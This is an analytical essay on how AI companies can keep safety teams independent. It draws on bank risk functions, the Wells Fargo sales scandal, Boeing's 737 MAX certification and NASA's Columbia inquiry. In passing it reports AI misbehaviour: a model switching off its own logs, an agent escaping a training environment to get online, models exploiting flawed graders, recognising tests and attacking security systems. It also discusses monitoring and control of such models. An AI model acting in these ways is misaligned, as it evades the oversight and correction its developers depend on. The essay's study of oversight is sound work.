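Banks, aircraft makers and space agencies have long employed people to check the work of colleagues who are under pressure to lend, build or launch. The failures they fear are rare and very damaging, so their experience is closer to an AI safety team's problem than Facebook's experience with angry comments, which appear every day. David Robinson made a similar comparison when he urged AI companies to learn from nuclear plants. Several of these organisations had formal checkers but discovered only after a scandal or a disaster how little those checkers could do.

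### The three lines of defence in banks

Large banks usually divide responsibility for risk among "three lines of defence". The business units that lend and trade own the risks they take and are supposed to manage them. A separate risk function, typically under a chief risk officer, sets limits and challenges the business units' decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board. If a lending team wants to finance another office tower, for example, the risk function might object that the bank already has too many property loans. The auditors might later review 50 loan files to see whether anyone had taken such objections into account.

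This works only if the risk function has some power over the people who earn the bank's money. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli 2012; Journal of Finance, 2013) tested whether banks with stronger risk functions had lower risk. The main rival hypothesis was that banks appoint risk managers "merely to satisfy bank supervisors" while traders and executives keep the real power.

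They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of American banks, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They collected six facts about each company for each year from 1994 to 2009, using annual reports and other filings.

| Part of the index | Average across companies and years |
|---|---|
| The company has a chief risk officer | 80.6% |
| The chief risk officer is an executive officer | 40.2% |
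| The chief risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The chief risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has financial experience | 30.7% |
| The risk committee met more often than the average committee | 43.9% |

They combined the six into a single index with principal component analysis, the method Ren and colleagues used to get one capability score from a dozen tests. Their main measure of danger was tail risk, a company's average share price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

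Companies that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would lower a company's loss on its worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

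Strong risk officers may not have caused the difference, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture, and the association remained. But a bank that becomes more cautious after a scare may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes couldn't explain the whole result, though the researchers thought that both growing caution and strong risk officers mattered and that their effects were very hard to separate. One apparent benefit, smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities during the crisis, disappeared when the researchers adjusted more carefully for company size.

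They also checked whether banks learned from the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks with the worst losses that year did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did afterwards, and they scored lower on the index for the next decade. A bad experience doesn't reliably lead a company to give more power to the people who check its risks.

The index measures rank, pay and the board's attention, but not whether the chief risk officer can refuse a trade. The study is therefore better evidence for giving the officer standing than for giving the officer a veto. It also suggests that the title alone does little. Only 40% of the companies had a chief risk officer in 1994, but by 2008 all of them did, including those that were doing badly in the crisis.

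### Wells Fargo's risk officer could only persuade

Wells Fargo had a chief risk officer, a risk function and internal auditors while branch employees were trying to meet sales goals by opening accounts that customers had not authorised. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for such practices between January 2011 and March 2016. Its independent directors then commissioned an investigation, and the resulting *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes what staff in the bank's control functions did while this was happening.

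The branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, which had its own risk officer. She reported to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and had a weaker, "dotted-line" link to the corporate risk function. The chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, relied on her for information and had no authority to order changes.

Loughlin did notice the problem. In 2012 a regional manager, Lisa Stevens, told him that the sales goals were unrealistic. He asked Tolstedt's division to explain them to the bank's risk management committee, but found the presentation unsatisfactory and full of jargon. Soon afterwards Tolstedt told Stevens to stop talking to Loughlin. When the division's head of planning wrote to him about sales goals, Loughlin suggested that a target based on revenue might be better, and added, "Just thinking out loud." The directors concluded that he could do little more than "cajole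 and persuade". A chief risk officer with authority over the division could have required it to try a different target.

Other people saw parts of the problem. Employment lawyers handled individual cases, and the human resources department kept records of dismissals that nobody combined. Auditors tested the division's controls and found most of them effective, but did not think it was their job to ask why so many employees were breaking the rules. The dismissals reassured some executives. Roughly 1% of the division's staff were dismissed each year, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, took this to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. Until well into 2015, the control functions also believed that customers had suffered no harm, because they counted only financial losses such as fees.

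Wells Fargo's managers favored leaving risk control in the divisions because they thought the people closest to a business understood its risks best, and they believed this approach had helped the bank get through the 2008 crisis relatively unscathed. OpenAI's supporters make much the same case for placing risk specialists beside its engineers. The managers may have been right about loans, since a division that lends carelessly eventually loses its own money. But accounts that customers didn't want improved the sales figures of the Community Bank division, so it had little reason to look for the harm.

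The directors were also judging a company they were responsible for. In *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, Bloxham (2017) argued that they had, with minor exceptions, ignored their own central role in the scandal. They did admit that they should have centralised the risk function sooner, insisted on more detailed plans and pushed harder for Tolstedt's removal. In 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk staff from its business units to the central risk function and planned to move 1,100 more the next year.

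This did not satisfy the Federal Reserve (2018), which told the board to make sure that risk managers had "sufficient stature, authority, and resources" and were independent of the business lines. It also barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, and lifted that limit only in June 2025. A chief risk officer can argue for more staff much more easily when the company can't grow without them.

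### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner, but it relies on manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. At Boeing, these employees, called authorised representatives, are supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing pays and promotes them.

In November 2016, at the height of its work to certify the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who represented the FAA in certifying its aircraft. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff published them in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). More than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those reported it in more than one situation. In their comments,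 respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both Boeing's expert on a subject and the FAA's judge of it.

When members of Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39%, he emphasised that 97% of the employees surveyed understood the process for reporting undue pressure. Both figures can be accurate, since many employees knew how to report undue pressure and still had some to report.

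The survey recorded what people felt, so it can't establish that those feelings led anyone to approve an unsafe design. Boeing's chief engineer testified that the company trained managers in how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's response and agreed with it. But two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system that relied on a single sensor repeatedly forced their noses down. The committee documented several cases in which representatives did not give the FAA important safety information about the aircraft, according to AirInsight. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, Claims Journal (2020) reports.

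Schedule pressure also reached the factory. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager on the 737 assembly line, asked the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted employees were bypassing procedures. When he said the military would stop in such conditions, the programme head replied, by Pierson's account, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Pierson could only recommend a halt, and Boeing went on raising its output from 47 aircraft a month to 52. He retired early that August. The committee's staff found no evidence that the problems he reported contributed to either crash.

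Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose as representatives and give them advisers from its own staff, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work. In February 2024, more than five years after the first crash, an expert panel that the act created reported that Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising, but that managers could still influence the salaries and layoff rankings of representatives who might have to disappoint them.

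The committee's staff also blamed the FAA, which they thought had come to favour Boeing. A representative who reports a problem to a regulator gains little independence if the regulator's managers side with the company.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident as much to NASA's culture and structure as to the foam.

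Foam had struck shuttles over 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. They were also trying to keep to the International Space Station's construction schedule. The board concluded that shrinking resources and the emphasis on the schedule gradually led managers and engineers to miss signs of danger.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessing the strike asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the flight was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. The board thought that in dangerous work, the people who want to continue should instead have to show that it is safe. The Birch researcher studying the missing logs would be in the same position as the engineers if she had to demonstrate a serious danger before she got the computing power to look for one.

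NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. In practice, the shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's field centres, so its budget affected how much checking it received, and the safety experts' jobs depended on the programme they were checking. One division chief at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters on safety. Before each launch, the chief also ran a review that was supposed to be an independent assessment of the chief's own activities.

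The board proposed an independent technical authority, a group of engineers outside the programme who would decide on its technical requirements and on any waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. A programme manager who decides on waivers also has to consider cost and the launch date. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, according to Warwick in FlightGlobal. At the time, NASA listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

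The board also wanted an independent safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level, according to the executive summary carried by Spaceflight Now. Its favourite example, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, goes beyond reviewing other people's work by making the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety. These engineers know the reactors in depth, and their director serves at least eight years. The programme had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

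This partly supports the case for integration, because the Navy's engineers were close to the technology, but they were separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for those rockets, against 14.6% for commercial ones, though the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected reliability.

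NASA founded an engineering and safety centre later in 2003 to run its own tests and analyses. By the time shuttles flew again in July 2005, NASA had made its chief engineer responsible for an independent technical authority. A year later the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching Discovery because foam could still come off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. Both officials had stated their objection before the launch, and Griffin had to overrule them openly and give a reason.

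### How a rule turns into an office and then into proof

NASA had received similar advice before. After the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency and independence from its programmes. NASA created a headquarters office within weeks but did not give its head direct authority, and the programmes still funded safety staff elsewhere in the agency. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, and the Columbia board found the same arrangement 13 years later.

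Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how organisations respond in this way to laws against employment discrimination. The process, known as symbolic compliance, begins with a vague rule. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work by race, sex and other characteristics, but did not clearly define it. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains in its account of her 1992 article that employers had to work out for themselves what discrimination meant and how to measure compliance.

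An employer in that position can't be sure which promotions a court would find unfair, but everyone can see whether it has appointed an equal opportunity officer. The officer needs something to do, so she writes a grievance procedure. Other employers hear about it from lawyers and personnel managers and adopt their own. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced personnel practices at 52 organisations and found that civil rights law had made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, which encouraged the spread of formal procedures for fair treatment.

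The last step happens in court. Suppose an employee sues because her manager has never promoted a woman, and the employer shows the court its officer, policy and grievance procedure. If the judge accepts these as evidence of fair treatment without anyone checking who was promoted, the employer has helped to define what the law requires.

None of this requires bad faith. The officer may believe in her work, and an employee with a grievance is probably better off with a procedure than without one. But the company, and eventually the court, may stop checking whether the procedure changes anything. Muilenburg's 97% measured the procedure, while the 39% was closer to a measure of the conduct the procedure was supposed to prevent.

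An AI company could go through the same steps. A law might require it to manage "serious risks" adequately. The company might then appoint a head of safety, who writes a framework and publishes a system card with each model. After a few years, officials may come to treat a complete system card as proof that the company manages its risks, even if no test result has ever changed a launch.

### What American prosecutors ask

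The US Justice Department has tried to avoid being taken in by compliance programmes that exist mainly on paper. When its prosecutors decide whether to charge a company with a crime, and what penalty to seek, they consider whether the company had a working programme to prevent misconduct. The department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which it last revised in September 2024, lists questions for them to ask, including several about the autonomy and resources of the people who run the programme:

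- Do compliance officers report directly to the board or its audit committee, and do they meet directors without senior managers in the room?
- How do their rank, pay and access to decision-makers compare with those of other important functions?
- Has the company turned down their requests for resources, and on what grounds?
- Can they get the data they need?
- Has the company ever stopped or changed a deal because they objected?

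Some of these questions would have been awkward for Loughlin to answer, despite his rank. The question about refused resources would also have been worth asking OpenAI about its Superalignment team.

Companies can prepare for such questions. They can easily schedule a private meeting with directors and discuss nothing important. Cancelling a deal for show is harder because it costs the company money, although a careful company might go years without needing to cancel one. Companies also have some reason to take the questions seriously, because a prosecutor can demand documents and good answers may reduce the penalty.

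### What AI companies can and can't borrow

The lesson that applies most directly to AI companies is about who controls careers and budgets. The Community Bank's risk officer reported to Tolstedt, Boeing's managers influenced the representatives' pay, and the shuttle programme paid for its own safety checks. An AI safety researcher is in a similar position if her manager also runs the research that her findings might delay, as critics of OpenAI's July merger pointed out. Her company could change who decides her promotion without a new law or scientific method.

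Other arrangements are harder to copy because they depend on institutions outside the company. The Federal Reserve could stop Wells Fargo from growing, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Both regulators acted too late, but a risk officer can still cite the threat of such action when arguing with a more powerful colleague. AI regulators are newer and have little experience of approving or blocking individual models, so safety staff at AI companies often must rely on rules their own employers wrote.

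AI companies also lack a comparable record of accidents. Ellul and Yerramilli could compare 72 companies over 16 years, with daily share prices. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, and they have reorganised their safety teams so often that nobody could do a similar analysis. In aviation, official investigators examine the wreckage and publish what they find, whereas the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked within limits that OpenAI set.

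The lack of agreed standards may be the hardest problem. NASA's engineers could argue about whether to waive a requirement because the requirement was written down. Nobody has established how often an AI model may switch off its own logs before its developer must stop using it, and a company's rules on dangerous capabilities can change, as Anthropic's did in February 2026. An independent technical authority at an AI company would therefore have to write many of the requirements as well as enforce them. It would need people who understand the newest models well enough to do that, and most of those people work on the research teams it would be checking.

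## Which team traits resist redirection?

A company can protect a safety team's agenda by, for example, having the team report to the board or reserving computing power for it. Nobody has compared AI safety teams with and without these protections. The ranking below therefore relies on evidence from older industries, economic theory and a few episodes at AI companies, and the order of neighbouring rows is debatable.

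| Trait | Evidence that it helps | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line to the board or chief executive | Moderate | A statistical study of banks; inquiries into scandals and accidents |
| Written stop authority with a named holder | Moderate | The same inquiries; a few delayed AI models |
| Leadership that survives one resignation | Weak | OpenAI teams that closed when their leaders left |
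| Budget and computing power that product managers can't reclaim | Weak | One well-documented failure |
| Launch support split from long-range research | Weak | Economic theory; Anthropic's experience with its testing schedule |
| Measures of success chosen by the team | Weak | Economic theory; interviews with ethics staff |
| Ties to outside researchers | Argument alone | |
| The right to publish | Argument alone | |
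| Staff who are hard to replace and willing to leave | Argument alone | |

### Reporting to the board or chief executive

Whoever controls a safety team's budget and promotions can change its agenda without giving a formal order, so product managers will find it harder to redirect a team that reports to someone senior to them. The best evidence is still the study of American banks, where banks with better-paid, higher-ranking risk officers tended to lose less on their worst days. That study measured the officers' overall standing, not just whom they reported to.

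A chief executive protects a safety team less well than a board does, because he also answers for revenue and launch dates. Sam Altman was one of the four directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI (2024) announced it. He left later that year, and Zico Kolter now leads the committee. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

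The committee has used that power. In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't tell Fortune whether the committee had ever halted a release, but at the 2026 trial he testified that it had twice formally requested a delay. He added that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers OpenAI's restructuring a loss for the public, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. The reasons for the delays aren't public, so the committee may have found something dangerous or just wanted a report finished.

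Its members are part-time directors who depend on the company for information, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Suppose OpenAI sends them a 200-page report on Monday and plans a release for Friday. If they doubt a result, they can ask the report's authors to check it or ask for more time, but they can't repeat the test themselves.

They also have divided loyalties. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company, and nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition meant to reduce this overlap, which requires at least two directors, including the committee's chair, to sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year. By September 2026, with about a month left, Kolter was still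 the only director who did. Meanwhile, OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

### Written stop authority with a named holder

A researcher who wants a release stopped has to know who can order that. If the company has put this power in writing and named who holds it, colleagues can also ask that person afterwards why they didn't use it. Wells Fargo's chief risk officer could only persuade, which shows how little a senior title achieves without the power to order a stop.

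OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, is in a similar position. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it reviews a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, so it can't block a decision by delaying. The board can reverse that decision. Company leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms, so they can replace a persistent objector when her term ends.

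Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant training and release decisions, reviews major contracts and checks whether the policy gets enough resources. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what should follow from it. The policy includes no procedure for settling disagreements between them.

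Their approval isn't enough in one situation. Suppose a new model could help a criminal make a chemical weapon, but a competitor's model already offers the same help. Anthropic might argue that releasing its model would add little danger. If this kind of argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors, must both approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as an extra commitment for special cases. The commitment is sensible because a company in a race can nearly always say that its rivals are just as dangerous.

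Anthropic's duty to delay applies only to a model that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Even then, it applies only in certain competitive conditions, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else. In other cases, Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" a pause.

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group because it approves releases itself, but it is part of the lab that builds the models. The AGI Futures Council can only advise.

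Written authority can fail if the company rewrites it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight. In April, for example, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose all changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The people the policy is supposed to restrain therefore also draft it.

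OpenAI's framework shows that a rule can also fail because nobody updates it. OpenAI published the current version in April 2025 and expected to revise it before any model reached the Critical level. It had not done so by August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level in cyber capabilities. Staff had the authority to stop work on Astra, but they had no agreed list of the safeguards needed to restart it and had to write one during the pause.

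People may also use their authority too slowly. OpenAI wants its new monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous run should stop within about an hour. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports a much slower response to an agent that had escaped from a training environment.

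### A protected budget and share of computing power

Product teams always have an urgent use for spare chips, while a safety experiment can usually wait another week. A safety team with a reserved share of compute doesn't have to argue for chips every quarter. OpenAI's unmet 20% compute pledge shows how easily such a promise fails when nobody has defined the share or given the team a way to claim it.

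OpenAI's new monitoring rule may protect computing power better than the pledge did. OpenAI ties monitoring to training runs and tests, so if researchers run twice as many models, the monitoring budget should roughly double without anyone asking. A manager who wants those chips back has to change a safety rule, which is more conspicuous than turning down a request.

This works only for safety work that accompanies a training run or test. The Birch researcher who wants to know why her model switches off its logs has no run to attach her request to, so she would still need a reserved budget. The company would also have to stop product managers from getting around that budget, for example by borrowing the two engineers who know how to use her chips.

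### Separate launch work and separate goals

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended giving easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. Anthropic's experience suggests why a safety team might need this separation. Its original policy required it to test models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the old schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. The schedule had this effect even though all of the work concerned catastrophic risk.

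Anthropic doubled the interval between tests just after finishing a round three days late, and a sceptic could argue that it relaxed the rule because of the delay. The company's explanation is still believable, because it could have excused a three-day delay without doubling the interval. It could also have kept the schedule and hired a separate group to improve the methods.

Splitting the work between a launch group and a research group has its own risk. Because executives deal with the launch group every week, they may come to regard it as the real safety team. The research group could then lose staff or access to new models the next time a launch runs late.

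A safety team that chooses its own measures of success can avoid having to use the product team's measures, which ethics staff at technology companies often had to adopt. No AI company has published a comparison of teams that set their own goals with teams that don't.

But a team might choose goals it knows it can reach. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of the safety goals on which it grades itself. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how keeping different data could improve its safeguards. Both may be useful, but a company can launch a project without becoming any more secure. Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed ones.

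Birch's team could propose a measure such as the share of sabotage attempts that its monitoring catches. If another group planted 100 attempts and the monitoring caught 70, the team could work on raising that 70% even though no customer had asked for it. The other group would have to choose the attempts, since the team could otherwise raise its score by planting easier ones.

### Publishing and outside contacts

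Publishing might protect an agenda because a researcher can cite her public programme of work when her manager wants her for a launch. It also gives her a reputation outside the company. Sharing information internally might help too, by letting staff notice when a commitment has lapsed. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

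OpenAI and Anthropic now have rules that could help safety teams resist redirection. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic promises to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, and not to use contracts that stop former staff from raising safety concerns.

But publishing can reveal redirection without preventing it. Google DeepMind's AGI safety group publishes a lot, and announced its own move toward production work in one of its publications. A manager can also approve papers on some subjects more readily than others, and researchers will notice which ones.

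Outside collaborators may expect a project to continue and ask questions when it stops. They can also supply expertise the company lacks. But a safety team keeps these contacts only while the company tolerates them, as the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI show. Korbak and colleagues write that the company was making up its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. By their account, Mikita Balesni had also kept his managers informed about his outside work and removed sensitive details before sharing material. If so, a cautious colleague would conclude that it is safer not to contact outsiders. OpenAI disputes their account, but unclear rules could discourage staff from outside contact whichever side is right.

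In November OpenAI made formal agreements with outside groups that will work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. With such agreements, employees at least know which outsiders they may talk to. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

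A short contract also gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company. To counter this, Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

### Staff who might leave, and leaders who do

A manager will hesitate to move people onto refusal training if she expects them to resign and can't replace them. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff brought Altman back as chief executive by threatening to resign. A safety team of 25 has much less leverage than they did, because most of the company took part and they were supporting its most powerful executive.

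The threat to leave also stops working once people carry it out. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. The company did not restore the Superalignment team. Willingness to leave may even speed up redirection, because the people who care most about the old agenda leave first.

A team's survival after a resignation depends partly on how much of its influence belonged to one person. OpenAI closed Superalignment when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, and AGI Readiness when Miles Brundage left. In July 2024, it reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the first head of its Preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor left the job after about eight months, and the next head OpenAI hired, Dylan Scandinaro,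 held it for around five.

These cases don't prove that weak succession destroyed the teams, because leaders may resign when they see that a team is finished, and the company may then find it convenient to close the team. But a company can make closure harder by writing the leader's post into its policy, as Anthropic has done with its Responsible Scaling Officer. If the officer resigned, Anthropic would have to appoint a replacement or publicly change the policy.

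Long terms for leaders might help too. The US Navy keeps the director of its nuclear propulsion programme for at least eight years, while OpenAI expects the chair of its advisory group to rotate. Rotation keeps the group from depending on one person, but it also gives company leaders regular chances to pick someone easier to work with.

### What the European code asks

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers several of these traits. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code asks companies to divide up responsibility for severe risks, give the responsible people enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

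The division of responsibility resembles the three lines of defence in banks. A company can meet the code's standard by giving a board committee oversight and making the executives who run research and products responsible for the risks they create. Another executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors their work, and auditors check that the whole system is adequate. OpenAI's Mia Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so under this arrangement she could be responsible for the risks, but someone else would have to monitor her work.

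The resources the code calls for include staff, money, information and computing power, but it sets no minimum share, so a company could comply with far less than the 20% OpenAI once promised. On culture, it calls for leaders who take risk seriously, room for staff to challenge decisions, and enough independence and suitable incentives for the people who assess risks. Signs of success include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and reporting channels that people use. These are better evidence than the existence of a channel, as Boeing's survey showed.

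OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it complies, makes the directors of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing severe risks in the EU. It mentions legal and compliance reviews and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases. Its section on responsibility names no executive who monitors risk independently of research, and gives no budget or measure of culture. The fuller version that regulators can see may include these details.

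The Irish directors could become useful overseers, but they are far from the engineers in California who train the models. If European officials accept a board and a document as proof of good risk management, the code could produce the kind of symbolic compliance that Edelman found in employment law.

### The case for working inside the research teams

Most of these protections separate a safety team from the people who build models, which could make the team less effective. It may hear about a training decision weeks after researchers have made it, or have to ask for access to a model that everyone else is already using. Researchers can also ignore people they rarely meet, particularly if those people mostly bring bad news. When OpenAI moved the Superalignment staff into other research groups in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping them separate might have been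 a mistake, partly because it could create "an us-versus-them dynamic".

Late access has become a more serious problem as more of the danger arises before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model, because the trouble began much earlier. A finished model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo was writing about outside evaluators, but an internal team that sees a model only in the last weeks before launch has the same problems.

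In Apollo's joint research with OpenAI, for example, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over the user's request as reinforcement learning went on. A researcher on the training team might notice this early enough to correct the grader without repeating much of the run.

The strongest argument for embedding safety staff in training is that they can make a model safer, while a reviewer with a veto can only keep an unsafe one from being used. Alignment work has changed recent models before release. Anthropic's engineers restored missing training examples after an early version of Claude Opus 4 proved too willing to follow harmful instructions. In 2026 OpenAI began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training its most capable models. It improved the reward models to penalise unsafe behaviour in more situations, trained models to be more honest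 about what they had done, and reduced behaviour that exploited flaws in the grading. Astra, unlike its predecessor, then never attacked the surrounding security systems in OpenAI's tests.

Both accounts come from the companies, and neither shows that the people responsible worked inside a training team. Anthropic's separate alignment researchers may have found the problem and passed it on to engineers, which would support a mixed arrangement. In both examples the company also wanted the fix, so they are little help in predicting what happens when a fix would take six weeks and a competitor is about to release.

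Embedding is weakest when fixing a problem would make the host team miss a deadline. If the Birch researcher joined the training team and traced the missing logs to a few badly designed exercises, she could remove those exercises in an afternoon, and nobody would object. But if the only remedy were to repeat the run, she would have to ask the manager who would miss the deadline as a result, and who might refuse even if her evidence were strong.

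### Embedded staff with a small independent group

A company could have both embedded and independent safety staff. Of Birch's 40 safety staff, 34 might work inside the research and product teams, while the other six form an independent group with the power to stop training or a release. The embedded staff would make most of the improvements and notice problems early, and the independent group would decide cases where safety conflicts with the schedule.

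This arrangement needs several of the traits. The six would need automatic access to training records, because otherwise the managers they might stop would control what they know. They would also need enough computing power to repeat a doubtful test. Someone outside research would have to decide their pay and promotions, or ordering delays would hurt their careers. An embedded researcher would need permission to go to the six without asking her own manager first.

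Pairing embedded staff with an independent group of six could still fail. Embedded staff may stop raising objections because they assume the independent group will. If the group has to review every launch, it may have no time to investigate anything else and become a launch team with a veto. Six people may also be too few to understand every model, so they could end up relying on embedded staff to interpret the evidence as well as supply it.

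No AI company is known to have the complete arrangement. OpenAI has an advisory group that knows the models but can't make decisions. Its board committee can delay a release but has no known staff. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the most important decisions with the chief executive. Google's responsibility team is no longer part of the lab whose forum approves releases.

The evidence that the combination works therefore comes mostly from outside AI companies, especially from the Navy's reactor programme, which has decades of experience with machines that change slowly. The nearest thing to a test at an AI company is Kolter's committee, whose part-time members obtained at least two delays. Giving the committee half a dozen engineers of its own, with access to the training records, would cost OpenAI very little and let the committee check what the company tells it.

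## How could an outsider tell the difference?

If a customer, reporter or legislator suspects that a company's safety team has moved to product work, they have to rely on what the company publishes and what its staff say in public. The OpenAI safety committee that Zico Kolter chairs, by contrast, can ask the company for documents. Public evidence can support a reasonable guess, but much of it is easy to fake or has an innocent explanation. A firmer answer requires someone with access to the company, and it matters who chose that person and what they may publish.

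### Signs anyone can read

| Sign | Redirected team | Independent team | How easy to stage | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays or changes credited to safety findings | Launches stay on schedule, and late fixes concern refusals or tone | An occasional delay, with the finding described | Hard, because delays cost sales | No delay: testers found nothing serious. Delay: the product wasn't ready |
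| Tests of internal deployment in system cards | Tests cover only what customers get | Tests also cover models that staff use | Fairly easy, with a weak test | The company is withholding details that would help attackers |
| Time allowed for testing | A few days before launch | Weeks, starting during training | Hard if outside testers can speak | Better tools have made testing faster |
| Rewritten commitments | Duties soften as a launch approaches | Duties change in both directions, with evidence | Easy, since any change can come with a reason | The old rule was badly written |
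| Job advertisements | Launch support and refusal training | Threat modelling and control of misaligned models | Very easy | The research posts are already full |
| Research mix | Methods that improve the product | Some work with no obvious customer | Fairly easy, with a few prolific researchers | Sensitive work stays unpublished |
| Reporting lines | The team's head answers to someone with launch targets | The head answers to the board or chief executive | Easy, since decisions needn't change | The team moved to get earlier access to models |
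| Departures | People who study long-range risks leave and nobody replaces them | The company refills their posts | Hard to hide, though contracts can limit what leavers say | Competitors pay more |

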